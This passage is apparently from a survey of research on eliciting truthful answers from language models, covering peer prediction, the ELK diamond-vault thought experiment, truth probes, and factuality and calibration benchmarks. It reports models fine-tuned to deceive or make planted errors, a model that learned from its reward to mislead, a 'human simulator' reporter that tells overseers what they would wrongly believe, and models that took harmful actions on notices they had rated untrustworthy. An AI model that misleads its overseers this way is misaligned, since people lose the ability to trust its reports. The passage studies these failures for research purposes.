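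With $s_H$ and $a_H$ known, the person's approval rate gives $\theta$, and the two equations then give $s_J$ and $a_J$.

Suppose the person approves 80% of true answers and 41% of false ones, as in the example, and half the answers are true. Suppose also that the judge approves 70% of true answers and 20% of false ones. If we treat the person's verdicts as the truth, the judge appears to approve 53% of true answers and 33% of false ones. The correction recovers the actual rates of 70% and 20%.

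Now suppose the judge tends to approve the same falsehoods as the person. It approves 30% of the false answers that fool the person and 13% of the others, which is still about 20% overall. The correction then estimates that the judge approves 81% of true answers and 9% of false ones, which makes the judge look much better than it is. If a developer used these figures to assess a worse model, with only 20% of its answers true, they would estimate that 29% were true.

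*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* proposes obtaining $s_H$ and $a_H$ from answers that experts have adjudicated. Without these adjudicated answers, repeated ratings or further assumptions, one fallible verdict per answer is generally not enough to determine the model's accuracy.

### Interpreting feedback through the person's beliefs

A person's verdict can reveal what they want even when they are wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Taken at face value, this feedback rewards putting the hand in front of the ball, but a developer who knows what the viewers believed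 can infer that they value grasping.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. For a behaviour $\xi$, let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present. After seeing an observation $o$, such as a video, the person believes that the feature is present to the extent $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. The person values the feature at $R_\omega$. The real value of the behaviour and the person's feedback are then

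$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The values $R_\omega$ are the same in both equations. A developer who knows the person's beliefs can use the feedback to solve the second equation for $R_\omega$, then put the result into the first.

Suppose a reviewer scores working code at +1 without noticing that it contains a security hole. If the reviewer never notices a hole in any program, the scores are consistent with the reviewer assigning any value to security holes, even a positive one, and a developer might then train a model to write them. But suppose the reviewer does notice a hole in another working program and scores it at −4. The developer can infer that the reviewer values a hole at −5 and correct the first program's score to −4, even though the reviewer never discovers the mistake.

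In general, feedback is enough to recover a person's values if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the person believed were present in the observations. The person can misjudge individual cases, but has to notice every relevant kind of problem at least sometimes. Otherwise, different sets of values can produce identical feedback but imply different judgements of actual behaviour. Prior knowledge of the person's values can remove some of this ambiguity.

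This paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It assumes that the person gives exact numerical scores. It also assumes that the developer knows the person's beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model of those beliefs can be enough. They suggest taking the real features from the internal activations of a very capable language model. The believed features could come from the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. They describe simulating the person's beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal.

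The method also recovers only people's values. When someone approves a false answer because they think it is true, their approval correctly shows that they want true answers, which the developer already knew. To tell which answers are true, the developer needs $\lambda$, which feedback doesn't supply. The proposal therefore relies on a capable model that already represents the truth internally. Training a model to predict human verdicts, a related idea, similarly depends on information the model has beyond those verdicts.

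### Peer prediction

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a third party predict someone else's answer, without using truth labels or human verdicts. Their slides illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the right answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, whereas someone who says three has no reason to predict four. A listener who can't do the geometry could therefore identify the better reasoner from the two people's predictions.

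For language models, several participants answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, predicts their answers. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is another participant's answer, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 20% to 50%, the score is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92. If reading it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. The procedure computes this score for every pair of participants. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. A separate score can reward the expert for predicting well.

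Honest answering is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. When everyone is honest, the average score equals the mutual information between two participants' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. A participant who changes their answers according to a rule can reduce this information but never increase it. No other equilibrium has a higher expected score, but some have the same score. For example, if all participants consistently swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would reveal just as much about one another.

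The proof assumes that participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone will answer. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy in large groups whose beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too widely. Both theorems are about honesty rather than truth, so a participant who believes a misconception does best by reporting it.

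In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

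But the original Llama could already give the answers that training restored. Applying peer prediction to an ordinary Llama made little difference, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make a model more accurate than it originally was. In addition, three of the four participants were honest. When Qiu and colleagues used Mistral 7B as the expert and made at least half of the participants deceptive, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. A weaker expert performed better, although its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

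Such cases fit a general pattern in which weaker experts often worked better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and gets a lower score. They saw the same pattern with the misleading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on imitated approval. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than correct ones.

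The correlation between average scores and accuracy across sets of questions also varied by subject. It was high in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), near zero in the humanities (0.02), and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method still uses some truth labels.

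Private knowledge is a more basic problem. If a model knows something that no other participant or expert knows anything about, revealing it doesn't help predict the other answers, so the model gets no reward for it. A model that knows more than everyone else could be in this position. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows, and they hope this would also make collusion harder. In their slides, they describe both fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

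## Whether training on checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones

Even peer prediction needs a few questions with known answers so that the developer can choose a suitable expert. Training starts from checkable claims, so a developer who wants true answers to other questions has to rely on what the model learns carrying over to them.

Whether it carries over depends on which rule the model has learned. At least two rules fit correct labels perfectly:

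- **The truth rule** is to say what is true, as far as the model's information shows.
- **The labeller rule** is to say what the labeller would mark as true, whether the labeller is a person, an answer key or a program.

A model trained on truth labels could learn to say what is true or to say what the labeller would believe. These two rules give different answers only where the labeller would be wrong. A developer has no reliable labels for those questions, so they can't tell from a perfect training score which rule the model follows.

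### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, developed this argument in several posts in 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world. Suppose it buys a share because it has inferred from executives' meetings that a merger is coming. When the owner asks what is going on, an AI following the truth rule mentions the merger. If it follows the labeller rule, it gives the answer a person would have given, and that person may know nothing about the meetings.

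*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more detailed example, in which an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they can tell what happened from the footage and the actions.

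Now suppose a complicated plan ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a convincing fake. The predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if it somehow represents the swap. Two reporters that both answered every training question correctly now disagree about whether the diamond is still there. The one that follows the truth rule, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", reads the swap from the predictor and answers no, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and answers yes.

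Another of Christiano's posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the answer of an idealised person as

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\bigl(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ is a possible course of events, $O(s)$ is what the camera would show if $s$ happened, and $\omega$ is what it did show. Suppose the person thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a perfect swap and that otherwise the diamond would stay in place. The footage looks the same in both cases, so the person is still 99% confident that the diamond is there. Careful reasoning doesn't help, because the footage lacks the information that the predictor has.

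### Why training might favour the labeller rule

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also by Christiano, gives two reasons to expect a model to learn the wrong rule. One is that the labeller rule may be simpler. A model that predicts the world well also predicts how people answer questions, so the labeller rule only has to point to that part of the model. The truth rule has to translate the model's internal concepts into ordinary language. Christiano's illustrative figures are 1,000 bits to describe the labeller rule and 10,000 to describe the truth rule, on top of a trillion bits for the world model both use.

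The other reason is that labellers make mistakes. If a mistake is predictable, the labeller rule reproduces it and the truth rule doesn't, so the labeller rule fits the data better. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to whichever answer its rule selects. Each predictable mistake adds about 6.6 bits more to the truth rule's loss than to the labeller rule's. Even if the truth rule were simpler by 9,000 bits, about 1,400 such mistakes would cancel its advantage. Christiano concludes that a developer who keeps collecting data with uncorrected errors will end up with the labeller rule, whichever rule was more likely at the start.

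He suggested removing the difference in simplicity by training a model to give both answers and requiring them to agree on questions that people answer correctly. In his example, describing both rules takes 11,000 bits, but requiring agreement rules out most possible models of how people use language, which saves 10,000 bits when describing the rest of the world. The total is then the same as for the labeller rule alone. To break the tie, he would add cases in which a quick labeller makes a mistake and a more thorough process catches it. He thought the specifics of this scheme were unlikely to hold up.

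### Replies to the argument

Simplicity could also favor the direct translator, because it only has to encode how the predictor represents a few concepts, such as the diamond's location, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues accept that this may hold for a small predictor. But if the predictor represented the room as atoms, the translator would need complicated rules for finding people or diamonds among them, while the model of human reasoning would stay the same size.

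A developer could instead penalize reporters that use a lot of computation. The human simulator has to reason from the footage each time, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising, but it works only if the training questions require such hard reasoning that the simulator needs a lot of computation.

Pretraining gives a different reason for optimism. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano considers a model that has read a lot of English and French and must answer questions about French sentences. Accurate answers, unlike convincing nonsense, resemble text it has already seen, so answering truthfully may be easier to learn. He expects this advantage to disappear on tasks no human knows how to do, because the pretraining text contains no accurate answers to imitate.

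Better labels also help, up to a point. Someone who secretly swaps the diamond knows what happened even if an observer is fooled, so training on that person's labels penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter that reasons from the evidence as well as any person could would still fit those labels, and it would miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. Labels based on later events have a similar limit. They penalize a forecaster that copies what raters believe, but not one that predicts what newspapers will report, even if the newspapers are wrong.

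The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that needs no extra labels. When two different situations produce identical footage, a human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator distinguishes them, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the truth.

Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would work however capable models became, so they rejected any strategy for which they could describe one plausible failure. Their counterexamples show that a model isn't guaranteed to learn the truth rule, but they don't show that models usually learn the labeller rule. Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to learn the labeller rule, and he expected experiments to run into more ordinary failures first.

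### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found such an ordinary failure in confidence training. They trained ten small open models to predict their own chances of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. The five datasets covered science, medicine and arithmetic, counting versions with four and ten options separately. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the task mainly tested what they knew.

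Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic, using about 90% of the questions for training and holding out whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, for testing. The arithmetic topics were much closer to one another. For example, the models were trained on easy addition and on medium and hard multiplication, then tested on easy multiplication.

Like EliCal's, the training used an added layer, LoRA and a squared-error loss. Its target was the model's accuracy on each question, defined as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The researchers trained each model five times on each dataset.

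On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. It improved for every model and dataset. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the confidence estimates came from the untrained models' text output but from the trained models' added layer.

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues also measured output consistency, which is how strongly a model's probability concentrates on one option. If it gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ to the $M$ options, then

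$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option equal probability and 1 when it is completely certain of one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88. A model that learned to report consistency as its confidence would be very confident in this wrong answer.

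On unfamiliar topics, the trained models' confidence roughly tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

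The pattern was reversed in arithmetic, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. To check whether arithmetic itself explained this, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table shows the average correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative figure means that confidence correlated more strongly with consistency.

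| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as test questions got further in meaning from the nearest training questions (a correlation of 0.49 across 38,581 test questions). The subject alone did not cause this, because the confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency even in arithmetic.

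The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When Yax and colleagues attached the added layer to the middle of the network instead of the end, confidence still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy.

They explain the difference by comparing two ways a model can judge its own knowledge, by its consistency and by its accuracy on a topic. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, so the model can use it for any question. An outsider could learn the model's accuracy on a topic by marking its answers, but that accuracy is a poor guide to other topics. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' earlier finding that many models could estimate other models' uncertainty as well as their own.

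Consistency is still useful, because the answer a competent model gives consistently is usually right. But Yax and colleagues suggest that a firmly held misconception may be undetectable from a model's internal signals, since a false belief can produce the same signals as a true one.

Labels can do better than this when the new questions are more like the training questions. In the EliCal experiments by Ni and colleagues, a thousand truth labels raised AUROC on five held-out datasets well above what consistency alone achieved. Those datasets also contained short factual questions, so they differed from the training data much less than medicine differs from arithmetic. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, and a larger model that reasons before answering might detect more of its own mistakes.

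### Pretending that checkable questions are uncheckable

Researchers can simulate the uncheckable case by withholding labels they have. Christiano suggested fine-tuning a model on questions about French grammar and word meanings, then testing it on tone. Bilingual speakers would grade the answers about tone, but only after training. In a variant, people who don't speak French would also reward answers about tone that look like the right kind of answer. The trained model might then either tell the truth about tone or make up plausible answers. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

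Most such experiments train on easy questions and test on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) that the results conflict. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions improved performance on hard ones almost as much as training on hard questions did. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on easy problems don't necessarily improve on harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems can generalise to them. The finding about reward models is encouraging because it suggests that a model could learn to mark answers that people can't.

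Kordi and colleagues looked for a clearer pattern by measuring difficulty more finely. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six tests and used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was for models. They sorted each test into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other groups.

Training on one group of questions helped most on the groups next to it in difficulty, and helped less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Neither training on the easiest questions nor training on the hardest produced consistent gains at every level of difficulty.

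However, questions that are hard for models are often not hard for people. Difficulty for models correlated with answer length at 0.56 on the mathematics test MATH, but at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. School grade and expert ratings also predicted it poorly. A claim is uncheckable because people find it hard, and a model may find the same claim easy. The results of Kordi and colleagues therefore don't rule out good transfer to questions that only people struggle with.

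The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones, much as one might train on three-step plans and test on five-step plans. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder problems, and reinforcement learning with GRPO did best. But when the problems represented the same procedure differently, the benefit was close to zero or negative. A two-stage training schedule recovered a significant part of the benefit.

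Another way to imitate weak oversight is to let a weak model write the labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than its supervisor, so it had not simply copied the labels. This is evidence against the labeller rule, but a model may be more likely to copy its labeller when the labeller is human. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human text, so it could predict human mistakes well, perhaps much better than it could predict a small model's.

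### Tests designed to mislead the training

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that many experiments of this kind use datasets that make success too easy. They built harder ones and tested methods trained on easy labelled statements, which compared the sizes of numbers, as well as methods that used no labels. They used Llama 3.1 models that had only had pretraining. Each challenge represents something that could happen on a real task without anyone noticing:

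- **A feature more noticeable than truth.** Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one at random and added extra punctuation, changed its tense, or wrote that a character agreed with it.
- **Unbalanced examples.** A developer looking for malicious code may have almost none to train on. In one dataset of computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe.
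- **Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgements scores in the middle.

No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. The researchers tested statements by politicians and other public figures, prompting for factual correctness in one condition and political leaning in another. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning in both conditions. They similarly detected toxicity in online comments when the prompt was about something else.

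A method that follows the character who agrees with a solution is following a simple version of the labeller rule, because it reports what somebody believes. Canavan and colleagues also tried averaging several predictors and combining easy labels with label-free training. Both helped in some cases, but neither solved the problem.

The researchers deliberately made these distractions strong, so we can't infer from the results how often training would fail on an ordinary task. But the results show that a good score on a clean dataset is weak evidence that a method has found the truth.

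### Looking for truth inside the model

Many of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested were truth probes, which use a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. If a model represents the truth internally even when its output is false, a probe could in principle act as the direct translator in the vault example.

A supervised probe learns from statements with truth labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained probes on five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using LLaMA 30b and an extra dataset about capitals. Their probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and layer.

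They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range across three layers of the model. For the last column, they added the original versions of the tested statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
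|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe for scientific facts that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%, because it would give most statements the wrong label. The probes for scientific facts that were trained without negations scored between 18% and 50%. They had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

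More varied training data would probably fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. A developer can label only statements whose truth is clear to people. On those statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". As in the two-rules argument, no choice of labelled data can rule out all of these alternatives for a probe, because people can't label the statements that would distinguish them from "true".

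### Probes trained without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the problem with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses the logical structure of truth instead of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false. CCS takes pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise the average of

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

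The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from achieving this by giving 50% to everything. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the method was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But it averaged only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model tested that has the same general design as today's chatbots.

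When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, the probes had a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers reported, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In one of those two layers, they gave an average probability of 97% to statements without a "not" and 4% to statements with one. These probabilities add up to about 1 and are close to certainty, so they nearly minimise the CCS loss without any information about truth. Burns and colleagues had normalised the activations to prevent this, but the same normalisation didn't work here.

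Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that many properties besides truth have the required structure. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is 1. Logical consistency alone therefore can't determine which property a probe finds.

CCS also cannot provide calibrated confidence. Suppose a model's internal information supports a statement at 60% and its negation at 40%. The probe's loss is 0.16 if it reports those figures, but only 0.0001 if it reports 99% and 1%. The loss therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however weak the evidence is. A proper scoring rule would prevent this, but it needs truth labels.

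### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

A probe that is more accurate than a model's answers does not necessarily prove that the model has the right answer and outputs a wrong one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and model answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J on three sets of questions. The last column combines the probabilities from the probe and the model.

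| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On the first two sets, when the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. The third set had more cases where the probe was confident and right while the model was confident and wrong, but the probe also made many errors there. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed that result.

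The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model got none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of data, it was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on the true or false claims. The probe remained 1.7 points ahead on the web questions. A developer with truth labels may therefore do better by training the model's answers directly.

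Probes could still be useful if a model learned to give some people wrong answers on purpose. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever one character's name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts the model answered correctly could usually still identify the right answer on prompts it answered incorrectly. But the researchers had planted these errors themselves. When Wen and colleagues tested a probe, it worked on planted deception but failed on a model that had learned from its reward to mislead.

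Tests can use contradictions that arise from a model's ordinary behaviour instead of planted errors. Anthropic has collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In some of them, a model under pressure contradicts a fact that it states correctly when the prompt is neutral. These labels record whether a model departs from its own belief, so they suit a test of honesty, but they wouldn't expose a falsehood that the model also states under neutral prompts.

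The most recent results on transfer are mostly negative. In the October 2026 version of their study, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that, across 16 open models, common kinds of probe found no reliable truth signal that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. They also found that models don't represent truth and falsehood as mirror images, which is a problem for methods that look for a single direction with truth at one end and falsehood at the other.

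### Which shifts training has survived

Training on truth labels has carried over best to new questions with a similar subject and form, such as another kind of arithmetic or another set of short factual questions. It has often carried over to moderately harder questions too, especially with reinforcement learning. It has carried over unreliably when the subject was very different, when the same problem appeared in a different form, or when something else in the text was more noticeable than truth. Calibration rewards follow a similar pattern. RLCR nearly removed calibration error on its training task but left a large error on other datasets.

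Whether the training carries over to uncheckable questions therefore depends on why nobody can check them. A calculation may be too long for a person to follow but closely resemble shorter ones with known answers, in which case the evidence gives some reason to trust the model. A claim in a new field of science may differ from every labelled question in subject, form and difficulty. The model's high confidence in such a claim may only mean that it would give the same answer if asked again.

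Christiano orders questions by whether people can answer them quickly, only with careful thought, only after very thorough analysis, or not at all. Experiments can train a model on the first two groups and test it on the third, because people can eventually label those questions. They can't label the last group, so evidence about whether training carries over to it will have to come from how well training carries over from easier to harder questions among the first three.

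## Testing trained models against labels and against human readers

Researchers can test a trained model only on questions that somebody can eventually answer. It helps to check separately whether the model's claims are true, whether its stated confidence is calibrated, and whether people who read its answers end up with true beliefs, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

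Suppose someone asks a model about a cold remedy. The model replies, with 99% confidence, that 95% of the people who took the remedy in a trial recovered within two weeks. The claim is true, and 99% of the claims the model makes at that confidence are true, so the model passes the first two tests. But it left out that 95% of the people who took a placebo also recovered, and without that fact many readers would conclude that the remedy works.

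Readers may also misjudge how confident a model is. If a model writes "probably" for answers that are right 65% of the time, and readers take the word to mean 85%, the model's usage is consistent but its readers are overconfident. Answering this third question requires people, or a good imitation of them, in addition to the truth labels that are enough for the first two.

### Tests of facts and abstention

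The company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one of the main current tests of factual knowledge, which covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. TruthRL's reward uses the same values, so under both, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

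Different measures treat the same "I don't know" very differently:

| Measure | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | Guessing |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | How confident the model was in each answer |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (lower is better) | Left out | 0 | 1 | How little the model knows |
| *TruthfulQA* truthfulness | 1 | 1 | 0 | Whether the answer is any use |

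In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The next table compares it with two models from earlier versions of the leaderboard, one from the time of GPT-5.5 and one from the time of GPT-6 Astra. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded score and accuracy, so they are approximate.

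| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time but came third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26, because it guessed often. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the latest rise. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers halved, while the share of questions declined or answered partly right stayed at about 9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 lacks the knowledge to answer, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

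Models rank differently by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On the earlier leaderboard, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that got 5 questions in 100 right, got one wrong and declined the other 94 would have a rate of about 1%, but hardly anyone would want to use it.

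Models might also score well because they saw the questions in training. Artificial Analysis checked this by comparing public questions with private ones across 86 models. The net scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The test does not collect a probability for each answer, so it can't measure calibration. It also tests recall of facts, so a model that does well may still mislead people in a long explanation.

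*TruthfulQA* counts "no comment" as truthful, so it favours models that avoid answering, which is the opposite of accuracy's bias. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects comparisons between languages. Professionals translated the questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and people marked the answers to 100 of them. The version of Llama 3 70B without instruction training appeared more truthful in Spanish (58%) than in English (36%), but only 67% of its Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% of its English ones. Uninformative answers are a weaker explanation for the same model's Basque results, where it was truthful on 54% of questions and informative on 91%.

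The answers a test allows can matter as much as the points it awards. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure in which the game program had information on whether the quest was possible, but the model did not. To stop playing, the model had to give a verdict. At first the only verdicts were "complete" and "unreachable", and the model chose one of them in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then added "incomplete" and ran the same four game worlds again, ten times each. The model made a definite claim in 7 games and chose "incomplete" in 28.

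All the "complete" verdicts were false, because the game ended automatically when a player succeeded. The first version yielded 22 false claims of success and the second yielded 7. In another set of games, adding a sentence that explained how to win reduced false verdicts from 18 in 59 to none in 58. However, "incomplete" could never count as wrong, so the model may have chosen it as the safe answer. Bronder also changed the instructions for a second model, which translated the player's words into verdicts, so that it chose the weaker claim when in doubt. The experiment used one player model in one invented world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests.

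### What a calibration score leaves out

A good calibration score sometimes hides an inability to tell true claims from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence by comparing the probability a model assigns to a claim after the words "The following statement is factually true" and after the same words with "false" in place of "true". The paper tests open models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same claims in eight languages.

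| Language | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |

The models scored much better on ECE in Hindi because their confidence values had mostly moved towards 50%. Half the claims were true, so giving every claim 50% would score an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, and the Hindi results are close to that.

A calibration score also depends on the share of test claims that are true. Suppose a method's 70% ratings are accurate on a test where half the claims are true, and the method is then applied to a source where only one claim in ten is true. If the model reacts to true and false claims as before, the odds that a claim rated 70% is true fall from 7:3 to 7:27, or about 21%. Srey and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they made the mix of true and false claims extreme. Their ECE rose from about 0.1 to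 0.4, and correcting for the mix lowered it to as little as 0.04. A developer needs to know roughly what share of the claims is false to make that correction.

Separating right answers from wrong ones remains the harder part. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most reported AUROC figures for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining has to discard more than half of its right answers. On 100 questions, that means losing at least 38 of 75 right answers. Developers are understandably reluctant to lose so many right answers, and the paper observes that most leading models rarely refuse.

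Finally, a model's stated confidence may have little influence on what it does. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices about matters such as payments, asked them to rate how credible each notice was, and then asked them to act on the notice. Even after rating a notice untrustworthy, the models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Harmful actions were on average 15 percentage points more common when the models were not asked for a rating. A calibration test that asks a model for its confidence may therefore not show how the model behaves when it isn't asked.

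### How far people and LLM judges agree

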